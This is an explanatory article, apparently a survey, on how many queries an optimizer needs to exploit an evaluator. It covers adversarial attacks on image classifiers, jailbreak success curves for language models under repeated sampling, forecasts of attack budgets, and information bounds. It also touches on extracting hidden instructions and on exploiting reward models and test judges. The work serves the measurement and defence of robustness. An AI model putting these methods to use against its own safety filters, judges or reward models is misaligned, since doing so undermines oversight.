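# How many queries an optimizer needs to exploit a particular evaluator

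## What counts as an interaction and an exploit

Many decisions rely on an evaluator that takes an input and returns a verdict, such as a spam filter, an examiner or an image classifier. All of these make mistakes, and anyone who can query them repeatedly can search for those mistakes. The number of queries needed depends on the evaluator, the search method and, to a surprising degree, how one counts. Image classifiers are the best-studied case.

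*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial-and-error program that takes a photograph an image classifier labels correctly, lays faint vertical stripes over it and submits the result. The classifier returns a score for every label. The program then shifts the colours of a randomly placed square patch a little and submits the picture again. It keeps the change if the correct label's lead over the next-highest label has shrunk, and otherwise discards it. The patches get smaller as the search goes on, and no pixel value may move more than 0.05 from the original on a scale from 0 to 1. The search ends when a wrong label scores highest or after 10,000 submissions.

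The classifier here is the *evaluator*: any system or person that takes an input and returns a score, label, choice or approval. The program is the *optimizer*, meaning any process that selects inputs to obtain a desired answer; a training run, an AI agent or a person can fill the same role. A *query*, or interaction, is one input shown to the evaluator together with the answer received. An *exploit* is an input on which the evaluator gives the answer the optimizer is after although, by the standard the evaluator exists to apply, it should not. The altered photograph qualifies because it still shows the same object under a different label. (Papers on classifiers call it an adversarial example.)

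The *query budget* is the largest number of queries an optimizer may make or can afford, 10,000 per picture in this case. Outside the laboratory, cost often sets the limit. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) cites a commercial filter for indecent images that charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, a search of a million queries would cost about $2,400.

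The same terms fit evaluators that have nothing to do with pictures.

| Evaluator | One query | An exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Test set: questions with hidden answers, for grading models | A set of predictions and the accuracy that comes back | Predictions that score better than the same model would on fresh questions |
| Reward model: a network that predicts which responses people prefer | A response and its score | A poor response with a high score |
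| Human reviewer | A piece of work and the verdict on it | Faulty work that the reviewer approves |

A reward model's score is a *proxy reward*, which is optimized in place of the true quality it is meant to measure. The work needed for one query varies a good deal across the rows, and a single look at a test set may require training a whole new model. Earlier queries can also affect later ones, since a reviewer tires, learns and remembers the last attempt, while a frozen classifier treats the hundredth picture exactly like the first. Still, the query is an established unit. *COCO* (2016), a platform for comparing numerical optimizers, measures the length of a search in function evaluations rather than clock time.

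### What the optimizer knows

A query count is hard to interpret without knowing what access the optimizer had to the evaluator. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines *white box* access as full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. An optimizer with a complete copy can calculate which changes will raise the wrong label's score, so the number of queries no longer limits it. NIST studies this setting because it shows how a system performs against the worst possible adversary. With *black box* access, the optimizer has little or no knowledge beyond what its queries return. NIST places a range of "gray" cases in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters.

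Black boxes differ in how much they return. *Score feedback* includes a graded number, which lets the optimizer tell near misses from far ones. *Label feedback* gives only the final decision, such as a class name, match or mismatch, or accept or reject. Many commercial services return something in between. Google's Cloud Vision service, which Ilyas and colleagues got to label a photograph of skiers as a dog, returned scores for only a handful of top labels. The type of feedback can greatly affect the number of queries needed. In Ilyas and colleagues' tests on one classifier, the median search took 11,550 queries with all the scores and 2.7 million with only the top label. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) gives a lower figure for label-only attacks, often up to tens of thousands of queries.

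More feedback reduces the number of queries only if the method makes use of it. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) adapted the Square Attack to a service that returns the top label with its score. For most of the range up to 100,000 queries, the adapted attack did worse than an existing one that used only the label. A measured count therefore applies to one evaluator paired with one method, and someone may later find a better method.

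An optimizer may also have no access to the target. It then works on a *surrogate*, a substitute evaluator that it can query freely, and relies on *transfer*, which occurs when an exploit found on one evaluator also works on another. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) states that its search makes zero queries to the target. Suya and colleagues give the example of a malware author who cannot test a program on the victim's detector before sending it.

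An attacker who makes no queries can still have prior knowledge of the target. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, found that supposedly blind methods often use the target's training dataset or the number of classes it distinguishes, which inflates their reported success. For the same reason, Suya and colleagues classify attacks by the quality and quantity of the data available at the start as well as by feedback.

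This affects claims that a system is robust. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) ran eleven attacks against classifiers that read ballots and found that the measured robustness depended greatly on the access assumed. Standard transfer attacks mostly failed, so anyone who had tried only those would have thought the classifiers safe.

### How it searches, and for what

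The Square Attack is an *adaptive search*, meaning each query may depend on earlier answers. A *fixed* set of queries is one the optimizer could write down before making any of them, for instance 10,000 copies of a photograph, each with its own random noise. Both involve chance, and Andriushchenko and colleagues distinguish their random search from random sampling among the permitted pictures. With fixed queries, a failure doesn't improve the next attempt, so only the proportion of exploits among the inputs matters. An adaptive search can use near misses to find an exploit that random sampling would almost never find.

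The goal matters as much as the search. Write f_k(x) for the score that the classifier gives label k on picture x, y for the correct label and ε for the largest permitted change. An altered picture x′ must satisfy ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where the bars measure the size of the change. It is then

- an *untargeted* exploit if the label with the highest f_k(x′) is anything other than y;
- a *targeted* exploit if that label is t, a wrong label chosen in advance.

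If a classifier has 1,000 labels, an attack that counts any wrong label as a success has 999 possible targets, while an attack that must produce a chosen label has only one. Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, ran the Square Attack both ways on the same network with 10,000 queries per picture. It succeeded on 98.5% of pictures when any wrong label counted and on 70.1% when only the chosen one did. The two conditions are the same for a reviewer who can only accept or reject, because there is only one wrong answer.

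### The success curve

Some cases give way at once and others hold out for thousands of queries. For each case, let T be the number of queries up to and including the first exploit, with T = ∞ if none ever turns up. The *success curve* is

S(N) = the share of attempted cases with T ≤ N.

The curve never falls as N grows, and papers report its height at the budget as the success rate. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tests AI agents with illicit requests. It takes the same construction from survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times, but counts attack strategies tried instead of queries.

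A single number omits most of this information. On one network the Square Attack found an exploit for every picture, with a median of 11 queries and an average of 73, because a minority of pictures needed far more queries than the rest. The steep start of the curve matters most to someone who needs one exploit on any picture, but someone who must break a particular picture may find that it is one of those in the tail. Curves for different attacks can also cross. In Ma and colleagues' targeted tests, their main attack had the highest success rate at budgets below 1,000 queries, but several other attacks had higher rates by 10,000.

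A randomized search takes a different number of queries each time, even on the same picture. *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms* (2013), which covers randomized algorithms in general, warns that comparing them by expected run time is imprecise at best and can lead to false conclusions. It recommends comparing full run-time distributions instead.

Attempts to correct the success rate have the same problem. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, object that the rate counts an immediate success the same as one that took hundreds of calls. For attacks on language models, they subtract up to 0.2 from each success, in proportion to the square of the share of permitted steps used. For one of their attacks, the discounted rate was exactly four fifths of the plain rate on all three models (60% became 48%, for example). The formula gives this result when every success receives the full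 penalty, so here the discounted rate added no information about timing.

A worse flaw of averages is that papers usually report them over successes only. Suppose methods A and B attack the same ten pictures, with a budget of 1,000 queries per picture. A succeeds on four easy ones, in 10, 20, 30 and 40 queries, and fails on the other six. B succeeds on the same four in 5, 10, 15 and 20 queries, and on the other six in 100, 150, 200, 300, 400 and 500.

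| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures solved | 4 | 10 |
| Average over successes | 25 | 170 |
| Median over successes | 25 | 125 |
| Average on the four pictures both solved | 25 | 12.5 |
| Average with each failure entered as 1,000 | 610 | 170 |
| All queries divided by number of successes | 1,525 | 170 |

B is twice as fast as A on every picture that A can solve, and its success curve never lies below A's. But the usual average makes B look nearly seven times slower, because it includes the hard pictures that only B solved.

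Published query averages that leave out failures can make a weaker attack look more efficient. Ma and colleagues tested a stripped-down version of their attack that succeeded on 25.6% of pictures with an average of 399 queries, and a fuller version that succeeded on 99.4% with an average of 1,010. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries, the cap, raised the averages to 7,542 and 1,064. Against one network, Andriushchenko and colleagues' attack averaged 1,100 queries and a competitor's averaged 651, but the competitor's failed on 35.5% of pictures and theirs on 7.1%. On the pictures that all the compared attacks solved, their attack averaged 352 queries and the competitor's averaged 647.

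None of the corrected averages is neutral either. Restricting the comparison to shared successes discards the hard cases. Counting each failure as the capped number of queries makes the result depend on the cap. With a cap of 10,000 and the same six failures, A's average would be 6,010. The last row of the table follows a convention that *Benchmarking Evolutionary Algorithms For Single Objective Real-valued Constrained Optimization* (2018) describes. It estimates how many queries an optimizer needs for one success if it restarts after each failure. That estimate is reasonable when failures are bad luck, but much less so if A could never solve those six pictures.

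### What else moves the number

The first condition on an exploit is the size of the permitted change. Many label-only attacks start from a picture that already gets the label the optimizer wants, such as a photograph of a dog when the aim is to have the skiers labelled "dog". They spend their queries making it look more like the skiers without losing that label. Without a size limit, such an attack would succeed on its first query. *CGBA* (2023) therefore counts a success only when the remaining change falls below a threshold within the budget, so the query count depends largely on the threshold chosen. *Back in Black* (2021) found that published attacks differ in whether they require a wrong class, a limit on queries or a limit on size. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) says success rate, number of queries and size of change should be considered together, and *BlackboxBench*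 (2023) repeats its transfer tests at eight sizes from 0.01 to 0.08. Text, code and research proposals have no equally convenient measure of size, so a rule about which inputs are admissible takes its place. For example, a disguised piece of malware still has to run.

Someone also has to decide whether the answer was wrong. Suya and colleagues note that "wrong" can mean different from the true label of the original picture, from the classifier's own earlier label, or from the true label of the altered picture. These three definitions agree for small changes to pictures that the classifier first gets right, which is one reason testers choose such pictures. Another is that pictures it already gets wrong would count as successes without any work by the optimizer. The definitions don't reliably agree for language. Menon and Cheng used a second language model as the judge without calibrating it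 against human judgement, so some of their successes may be the judge's errors. If an optimizer can see such verdicts and select on them, it has two evaluators to exploit, and the judge may be the easier one.

Attackers can also do some of the work away from the target. Suya and colleagues cut the average number of queries to the target from 2,317 to 117 by first attacking four surrogates and using the Square Attack only on pictures that failed to transfer. The lower figure leaves out all computation on the surrogates. That is sensible for a defender, who can see, limit or charge for only the calls to the target. Menon and Cheng count only those calls because each one is a chance to detect the attack. But the attacker spends time on the surrogates too, and Suya and colleagues want papers to report local running time as well. In their own comparison of transfer attacks, one method did slightly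 worse than another after equal numbers of steps but better when both had the same time, because it ran nearly twice as fast.

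## Repeated attempts that learn nothing from failure

The simplest optimizer submits a randomly drawn input and repeats the process if it fails. It needs only label feedback and keeps no record of what it has tried, so an attacker can send all the attempts at once. Any method that learns from its failures ought to do better, so this one is a useful baseline.

Suppose that every attempt on a case succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened on the others. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the success curve is

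S(N) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the optimizer needs 1/p queries on average to reach its first success. To derive this, let m be the average. The optimizer always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p it fails and is back where it started, so m = 1 + (1 − p)m, which gives m = 1/p. A 1% chance of success per attempt means 100 queries on average.

A small chance of success per attempt grows quickly over repeated attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a published comparison of two attacks on language models, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first attack had 392 attempts at each case and the second had one. When p = 1%, an attack has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the two rates measure different things.

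For a frozen classifier, p is the share of exploits among the inputs the optimizer draws. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an input that failed once can succeed when resubmitted unchanged.

### Letting p differ between cases

Real cases differ in difficulty. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, work out what that does to the success curve. Their evaluator is a language model that should refuse harmful requests. Each request is a case, and a separate judge program decides whether an attempt got the model to comply. They assume that each case has its own fixed p and that these values follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. It has two parameters, a and b, and the density

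p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1) / B(a, b).

The constant B(a, b) makes the total probability equal 1, and the mean is a/(a + b). When a is below 1, the density rises steeply as p approaches 0, so many cases are very hard.

1. A case with success chance p is still unsolved after N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N.
2. To average over cases, multiply this by the density and integrate over p. The factor (1 − p)^N merges with (1 − p)^(b−1), which leaves the integral of p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b+N−1). By the definition of B, that integral equals B(a, b + N).
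3. The unsolved share is therefore exactly U(N) = B(a, b + N) / B(a, b).
4. The gamma function Γ extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole, and B(a, b) = Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a + b). Substituting gives U(N) = [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] × [Γ(b + N)/Γ(a + b + N)].
5. For large N, adding 1 to the argument of Γ multiplies its value by about N, and adding a multiplies it by about N^a. The second bracket is therefore about N^(−a), so

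U(N) ≈ [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] N^(−a).

This is a power law, and it falls far more slowly than the exponential (1 − p)^N. The approximation can be poor for small N, so Feng and colleagues correct it by replacing N with N + b + (a − 1)/2.

The beta-geometric model predates language models. *A comparison of the beta‐geometric model with landmarking for dynamic prediction* credits the demographer Bongaarts with introducing it to model how many menstrual cycles a couple needs to conceive. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) derived the same kind of power law for language models that try difficult tasks repeatedly.

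The distribution of p does not have to be exactly Beta to produce a power law, because the exponent depends only on the hardest cases, where p is near zero. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that a power law with exponent a appears if the density of p behaves like p^(a−1) near zero and, under mild conditions, only then.

If a = 0.4 and b = 4, the mean chance is 0.4/4.4, or 9.1%. If every case had exactly that chance, the optimizer would solve 95% of them after about 31 attempts, because 0.909^31 is about 0.05. With the Beta spread, Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is about 1.69, so N must satisfy 1.69 × N^(−0.4) = 0.05, which gives N = (1.69/0.05)^2.5, or about 6,600 attempts.

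| Attempts per case | Solved if every p = 9.1% | Solved if p follows Beta(0.4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 61.4% | 40.7% |
| 31 | 94.8% | 59.1% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 73.6% |
| 1,000 | practically all | 89.4% |
| 6,600 | practically all | 95.0% |

This is hard to see from the early part of the curve. Solving half the cases takes 8 attempts if all cases are equally likely to be solved on each attempt, and 18 if the chances are spread out.

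### Why the last successes come late

Each round of attempts removes mostly easy cases, so those that remain are harder on average, even though no single case has become harder. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) show in *More Bang for the Buck* that after n failures each, the unsolved cases have success chances that follow Beta(a, b + n), with mean a/(a + b + n). In the example, the mean chance falls from 9.1% at the start to 0.38% after 100 failures and 0.04% after 1,000. Fertility researchers reason in the same way, and *Time to Pregnancy* recalculates the likely conception rate after 6, 12, 18 and 24 cycles without a pregnancy.

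Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, for a given mean p, variation in p can only lower the success rate at N attempts. In their comparison, halving the unsolved share always takes about seven more attempts with a single p of 9.1%. Under the power law, halving it multiplies the number of attempts by 2^(1/a), which is about 5.7 when a = 0.4.

The formula 1/p is misleading here too. For a mean chance of 9.1%, it gives 11 queries per success, but Meir and colleagues show that the mean number of queries is infinite for any a below 1, because the hardest cases need so many. An optimizer that can choose its cases can avoid this problem. Meir and colleagues prove that when nobody knows the difficulties in advance, the best policy is to move to another case after every failure. With a large supply of fresh cases, this policy yields one success per 11 attempts in the example.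 They also tested it on real software issues, where a success is a genuine repair and not an exploit. Switching solved as many issues as persisting with each one, with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts.

For someone who needs just one success anywhere, the easiest cases matter most, so the exponent a, which describes the hardest cases, doesn't predict how soon the first exploit will turn up. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the chances of success on a small set of inputs and uses the ten highest to forecast the maximum in a much larger set. The method relies on extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, and its forecasts held up over up to three orders of magnitude.

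### Forecasting long searches from short ones

Feng and colleagues tested their forecast on 159 requests with three attack methods, two target models and two judges, 12 combinations in all. To establish the true success rates, they ran 10,000 attempts per request in each combination. They then gave the forecaster a random 100 of these. It fits a and b to the number of successes on each request, takes the observed success rate at n = 100 and extends it:

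S(N) ≈ 1 − [1 − S(n)] (n/N)^a.

The new forecast of the success rate at 1,000 attempts was off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. The baseline uses each case's observed success rate as p in 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of attempts. It therefore treats a case with no success in 100 attempts as impossible, although a case with a 3% chance of success per attempt fails 100 times in a row about once in 20. As a result, the baseline underestimates the attacker's success rate. In one combination, the baseline predicted 63% and the new forecast predicted 74%, while the true rate was 75%.

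That baseline is weak. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) had already compared a similar Beta fit with stronger baselines, including a straight line fitted to the curve on logarithmic axes. The comparison used mathematics problems, programming contests and harmful requests, with 10,000 recorded attempts at each. The Beta fit came closest, while the straight line often predicted success rates above 100%.

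A forecaster with a limited number of attempts should generally spread them over many cases. In a simulation with the same Beta(0.4, 4) and 10,000 total attempts, Feng and colleagues got the most precise estimate of a from about 10 attempts on each of 1,000 cases.

The fitted parameters also help explain why the success curves of two methods can cross. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the attack ADV-LLM beat a rival on a single attempt, but the rival had overtaken it by 15 attempts and led by 93% to 75% at 1,000. Choosing between them after one attempt per request would therefore have meant picking the wrong attack for a long search. ADV-LLM has a = 0.16 and b = 0.44, which puts most requests' chances of success near 0 or 1, so it tends to succeed almost at once or hardly ever. The rival has a = 0.37 and b = 2.14, which gives it a lower average chance per attempt (15% against 27%) but fewer nearly hopeless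 requests.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a related effect within one method when they varied how randomly a language model picks its words. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% across most settings, but the share of cases with at least one success in 49 attempts changed considerably, because the settings altered how many cases had a chance of success close to zero on each attempt.

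To capture this, Feng and colleagues propose *Budget@t*, the predicted number of attempts per case needed to succeed on a share t of the cases. Solving the power law for N gives

Budget@t ≈ [Γ(a + b) / ((1 − t) Γ(b))]^(1/a).

In the worked example, Budget@95% is the 6,600 found above. At a high target, a small value of a generally means a large budget, although the paper's comment on the formula mistakenly states the opposite. Feng and colleagues report three tests at 95%, in which they measured 200 attempts per case and extended the observed rate. They predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

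Those predictions are decent, but the furthest target was only 2.4 times beyond the data. Longer extrapolations are riskier because the power 1/a magnifies any error in a. If a were 0.35 instead of 0.4 in the worked example, the budget would be about 19,000.

### Where the assumptions can fail

Independence is a good assumption for fresh draws from a frozen model. Bay and Yearick tested it on 500 mathematics problems, with five separate runs of 256 attempts at each. After allowing for the difficulty of each problem, they found a correlation of about 0.0007 between attempts in the same run. But Kazdan and colleagues point out that the assumption excludes every method that uses the history of its attempts, so these formulas can't predict how many queries a search that uses feedback will need.

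The forecast also assumes that the evaluator stays the same. A reviewer who grows suspicious during the search lowers p, which makes the forecast too high, and a reviewer who gets tired may raise p. Feng and colleagues warn that a and b describe one set of cases under one combination of attack, model and judge, and may change if any of these does.

Their judge gives only yes or no, and its errors matter most in the tail. Suppose a judge wrongly reports success once in 1,000 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, it will have reported at least one success on 63% of the cases that are really impossible. The choice of judge made a large difference in Feng and colleagues' data. For the same attack on the same model, one judge put the success rate at 95% after 484 attempts, and the other put it at only 88% after 1,000. (Keeping the highest-scoring of N responses under a reward model is a different problem,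 because the score is graded.)

The judge can also be the evaluator under attack. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write programs repeatedly and checked them with standard tests. They ran more thorough tests on the programs that passed and found that some were wrong. Those programs are exploits of the standard tests, even though nobody had set out to find any. More attempts don't make a passing program more likely to be right. Problems that need many attempts tend to be harder, and Stroebl and colleagues found them more prone to false passes.

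The Beta shape passed a statistical check in 9 of Feng and colleagues' 12 combinations. The other three tended to have too many cases near 0 or 1. One of them produced the largest forecasting error, 6 points, but the errors for the other two were only 0.5 and 2.3. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a model that did not follow a power law. Attempts succeeded on every case within the budget, so there was no tail of very hard cases, and the success rate rose faster than a power law allows. A more basic limit is that very long searches depend on chances below 1 in 10,000, which Kazdan and colleagues could not measure even with 10,000 attempts per problem.

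### Cases with no chance of success

A Beta distribution puts no cases at exactly p = 0, so its success curve always approaches 100%. If a share z of the cases is impossible and the rest follow the Beta distribution, the curve becomes

S(N) = (1 − z)(1 − U(N)),

which levels off at 1 − z. Feng and colleagues offer this as an extension of their model. *Fecundability and Sterility by Age* applies the same idea to Japanese couples, with a sterile fraction in place of the impossible cases.

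Even a small z greatly increases the budget needed. If 5% of the cases in the worked example are impossible, reaching 90% success takes about 5,800 attempts per case instead of 1,170, and no finite budget reaches 95%.

Failures alone cannot show which cases are impossible. After 1,000 attempts in this example, 15% of the cases remain unsolved. About a third of these are impossible and the rest have a very low chance of success, but all have failed 1,000 times. A long run of failures therefore doesn't prove to a defender that a case is safe. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the forecasts assumed no impossible cases and still underestimated the true success rate in 9 of the 12 combinations, so there was no clear sign of a ceiling by 1,000 attempts.

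Whether p is zero also depends on the optimizer. If its way of drawing inputs never produces an exploit, p is zero, even when another source of inputs or an adaptive search would find one quickly.

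## How much each answer can reveal

An optimizer that learns from its failures may need far fewer queries than one that guesses blindly, or nearly as many, depending on what the answers reveal. Suppose an evaluator has a single weakness among 2^20 (1,048,576) candidate inputs, and the optimizer doesn't know which one it is. If each answer rules out half of the remaining candidates, 20 queries are enough, because halving 2^20 twenty times leaves one. If an answer only shows whether the submitted candidate was a hit or a miss, the optimizer has to try the candidates one by one. Since each is equally likely to be the weakness, this takes (2^20 + 1)/2 queries on average, or about 524,000.

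Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, gives this average as the exact optimum for hit-or-miss search. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) points out that the limit therefore applies to every method, including hill-climbing and evolutionary algorithms. Drawing candidates at random without remembering the failures takes an average of 1/p queries, or about 1,049,000, so memory can save at most half of the queries in this case.

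Both kinds of question have two possible answers, but a halving question splits the possibilities evenly and a hit-or-miss question hardly splits them at all. Information theory expresses the difference in bits. If an answer is "yes" with probability p, its entropy is

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p).

An answer with success probability p can reveal at most its binary entropy. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), which applies this formula to training an AI on pass/fail rewards, shows that the entropy peaks at 1 bit when p is one half. At p = 1/8 it is 0.54 bits. The first hit-or-miss question has p = 2^(−20) and carries about 0.00002 bits, because a miss was almost certain.

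Picking out one candidate from 2^20 takes 20 bits. Dividing 20 by the information in the first hit-or-miss question gives about 978,000 queries, nearly twice the true average. The estimate is too high because every miss shortens the list, which makes later questions more informative. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, warn that calculations about adaptive searches need care because the starting odds no longer hold once earlier answers have shaped the next query.

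An answer can also be unpredictable without being informative. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models a person choosing between two responses, where a number β describes how strongly the choice depends on the difference in quality. If β = 0 and the person has no bias towards either response, both choices are equally likely, so each choice has an entropy of 1 bit but reveals nothing about which response is better. For small β, the information in each choice is proportional to β², so halving β reduces it to about a quarter.

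### The same candidates with different feedback

The evaluator usually determines what kind of query the optimizer can make. Suppose the candidates are all strings of 20 zeros and ones, and one of them is the weakness. The table uses benchmark problems from Doerr's survey, except in the second row.

| What the evaluator returns for a submitted string | Possible answers | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it is the hidden string | 2 | 524,288.5 on average |
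| Whether the hidden string, read as a number, is larger | 2 | 20, plus one to submit the string itself |
| How many of its bits match | 21 | at most 21, changing one bit at a time |
| How many bits match before the first error | 21 | 11 on average |
| The sum of its matching bits' values, with the bits worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on | 2^20 | 2 at most |

The fourth row resembles a password checker that reports how many leading characters are right. The optimizer submits a random string, corrects the first wrong bit and resubmits it. About ten bits are wrong at first, and each takes one query to correct. In the last row, a single score determines every bit, because no two sets of matching bits have the same sum.

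The optimizer in the third row wastes information. A score from 0 to 20 could carry up to log2 21, or 4.4 bits. But if the optimizer changes one bit at a time, the score can only go up or down by one, so each answer supplies at most 1 bit. Doerr describes a better method for long strings of n bits, which needs about 2n/log2 n queries. It submits random strings and then works out which hidden string would produce all the observed scores. The optimizer can choose these strings in advance, and only its final submission depends on the answers, so a fixed set of queries can also do well when each answer can carry several bits.

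With k possible answers, a query reveals at most log2 k bits, so finding one of M candidates takes at least about log2 M / log2 k queries. This limit is easy to calculate but can be far too low. It gives about 20 queries for each of the first two rows. Doerr notes that it works best when all k answers are equally likely, which is unusual in practice. A random 20-bit string usually matches the hidden one in about half its positions, so the first score in the third row provides about 3.2 bits of information instead of the maximum of 4.4.

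The optimizer needs to find only one weakness, not learn everything about the evaluator. If 1,024 of the 2^20 candidates were weaknesses, scattered at random, a hit-or-miss search would take about 1,023 queries on average instead of 524,000. An optimizer given the location of one would need a single query. The query count therefore depends on both the number of weaknesses and the optimizer's prior information about them.

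### A lower limit for attacks on classifiers

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, apply this reasoning to classifiers with two labels. Their attacker submits up to q inputs, sees the label of each, and then chooses a rule that moves every possible input by at most ε. The attacker gets no more queries after that. This resembles an attack through a surrogate trained on the target's answers.

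Let V be the share of inputs that have an exploit within distance ε, which is the most damage an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier could do. The *query complexity* is the smallest number of queries, q, that lets some attacker produce a plan that succeeds on at least V/2 of inputs, with probability at least 99% over the random choice of training data.

The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the distribution of inputs, their correct labels and the training method. It doesn't know which m examples the classifier was trained on. If it did, and the training involved no other randomness, it could train an identical copy and would need no queries.

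The lower limit follows from counting:

1. An attacker that asks q yes/no questions can receive at most 2^q different sequences of answers, so it can produce at most 2^q different plans.
2. Let P be the highest probability that any single plan works on a classifier trained on random data.
3. The attacker's overall chance of success is therefore at most 2^q × P.
4. If the attacker may fail with probability at most δ, then 2^q × P must be at least 1 − δ, which gives

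q ≥ log2((1 − δ)/P).

For example, if no plan works on more than one in a million of the possible classifiers, an attacker who wants to succeed 99% of the time needs at least 20 queries. As with the hit-or-miss search, the true number may be far higher. If the evaluator returned one of k answers instead of yes or no, this lower bound would be divided by log2 k.

The limit assumes unlimited computing power, which real attackers don't have. Doerr gives the example of finding the largest group of members in a network who are all linked to each other. In a network of 100 members, 4,950 queries reveal every link and one more submits the solution, but finding that solution may take an enormous amount of computation. Real attackers may therefore need more queries than the limit, because they can't make full use of what they have learned.

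### Two classifiers with different limits

Głuch and Urbanke's first result concerns nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give an input the label of the closest training example. In their test task, the inputs lie on two parallel lines, one for each label, and the number of training examples is proportional to m. The classifier makes errors where one line has a long gap between examples, because the closest example may then be on the other line. Finding a gap in one place reveals almost nothing about gaps elsewhere, so the probability P that any one plan fits the random pattern of gaps shrinks exponentially as m grows. This means log(1/P) grows in proportion to m, and the attacker needs at least of order m queries.

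A classifier that separates the same two lines with a straight boundary is much easier to attack. The attacker can locate two points on the boundary by repeated halving and draw the line through them. Locating each point to within a millionth of the distance searched takes 20 queries, so the attacker needs about 40 in total, regardless of how many examples the classifier was trained on.

The second result concerns quadratic neural networks, whose hidden units square their inputs. The task is to tell apart points on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in d dimensions. Głuch and Urbanke prove a lower limit of order d queries, but only for a simplified stand-in for these networks, in which all the errors lie in one circular cap that covers 1% of one sphere and points in a random direction. They also describe an attack on the stand-in that uses on the order of d queries. The attacker submits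 random points, averages the positions of the misclassified ones to estimate where the cap is, and moves other inputs towards it.

The real network's errors have a more complicated shape, so they conjecture that it is at least as hard to attack. The boundary of that shape is an ellipsoid, which takes about d² numbers to describe, and they expect that some attack succeeds with on the order of d² queries. For 500 dimensions, the number of queries needed would then be somewhere between the order of 500 and the order of 250,000.

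Both proofs require the attacker's plan to come close to the greatest possible damage, whereas the definition requires only half of it. The results also concern plans for all inputs at once, and an attacker who wants an exploit for one input may need far fewer queries. A limit of order d would therefore not conflict with the Square Attack's median of 11 queries per picture, even though each picture consists of many thousands of numbers.

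Another of Głuch and Urbanke's theorems gives a lower bound on query complexity that depends on the classifier's error rate. Suppose that the error rate is at most r, that at least a share η of inputs have exploits, and that each input within ε of the data has a probability of at most C × r of being misclassified, taken over random training data. Then the query complexity is at least log2(η/(3Cr)). Głuch and Urbanke cite an earlier experiment in which a quadratic network had an estimated error rate of 10^(−20), although half of the inputs had exploits nearby. Even with C = 1, the most favourable value for such a network, the theorem would guarantee only 64 queries. Raising the guarantee by one query requires halving the error rate.

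Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, had already defined query complexity for an attacker who must find an exploit wherever one exists. They also studied a user who wants to check that a purchased classifier is robust. For some simple families of classifiers, no finite number of queries is enough. The hit-or-miss example suggests why, since ruling out a single weakness among 2^20 candidates takes a query for each candidate, and with infinitely many candidates the check would never end.

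### Measurements on language models

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tested whether attacks on language models need fewer queries when the models reveal more. They used seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three versions of OLMo 2 and two of Llama 4. The attacks tried to extract a developer's hidden instructions, to obtain harmful responses or to recover text that a model had been trained to forget. The attacker saw one of four things:

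- the answer alone;
- the answer and the probabilities behind the choice of each token (a word or part of a word);
- the answer and the model's written reasoning;
- all three.

Attacks needed about a thousand queries when the evaluator returned only its answer, about a hundred when it also returned token probabilities, and a few dozen when it showed its reasoning.

For each setting, Kaneko and Baldwin estimated I, the number of bits of information one response carries about whether the attack has succeeded. They plotted the number of queries N against I on logarithmic axes. If N is proportional to 1/I, the points fall on a line with a slope of −1. For two adaptive attack methods, the average slopes for the seven models lay between −1.03 and −0.97, so doubling the information roughly halved the number of queries. The slope stayed near −1 when they increased or decreased the randomness of the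 models' word choices.

A third method only rephrased its request until one version worked. Its slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, and revealing token probabilities made no difference because the method did not use them.

### Checking the theorem

Kaneko and Baldwin present these measurements as confirmation of a theorem. If the attacker tolerates a probability δ of failure, the theorem states that

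N ≥ log2(1/δ)/I.

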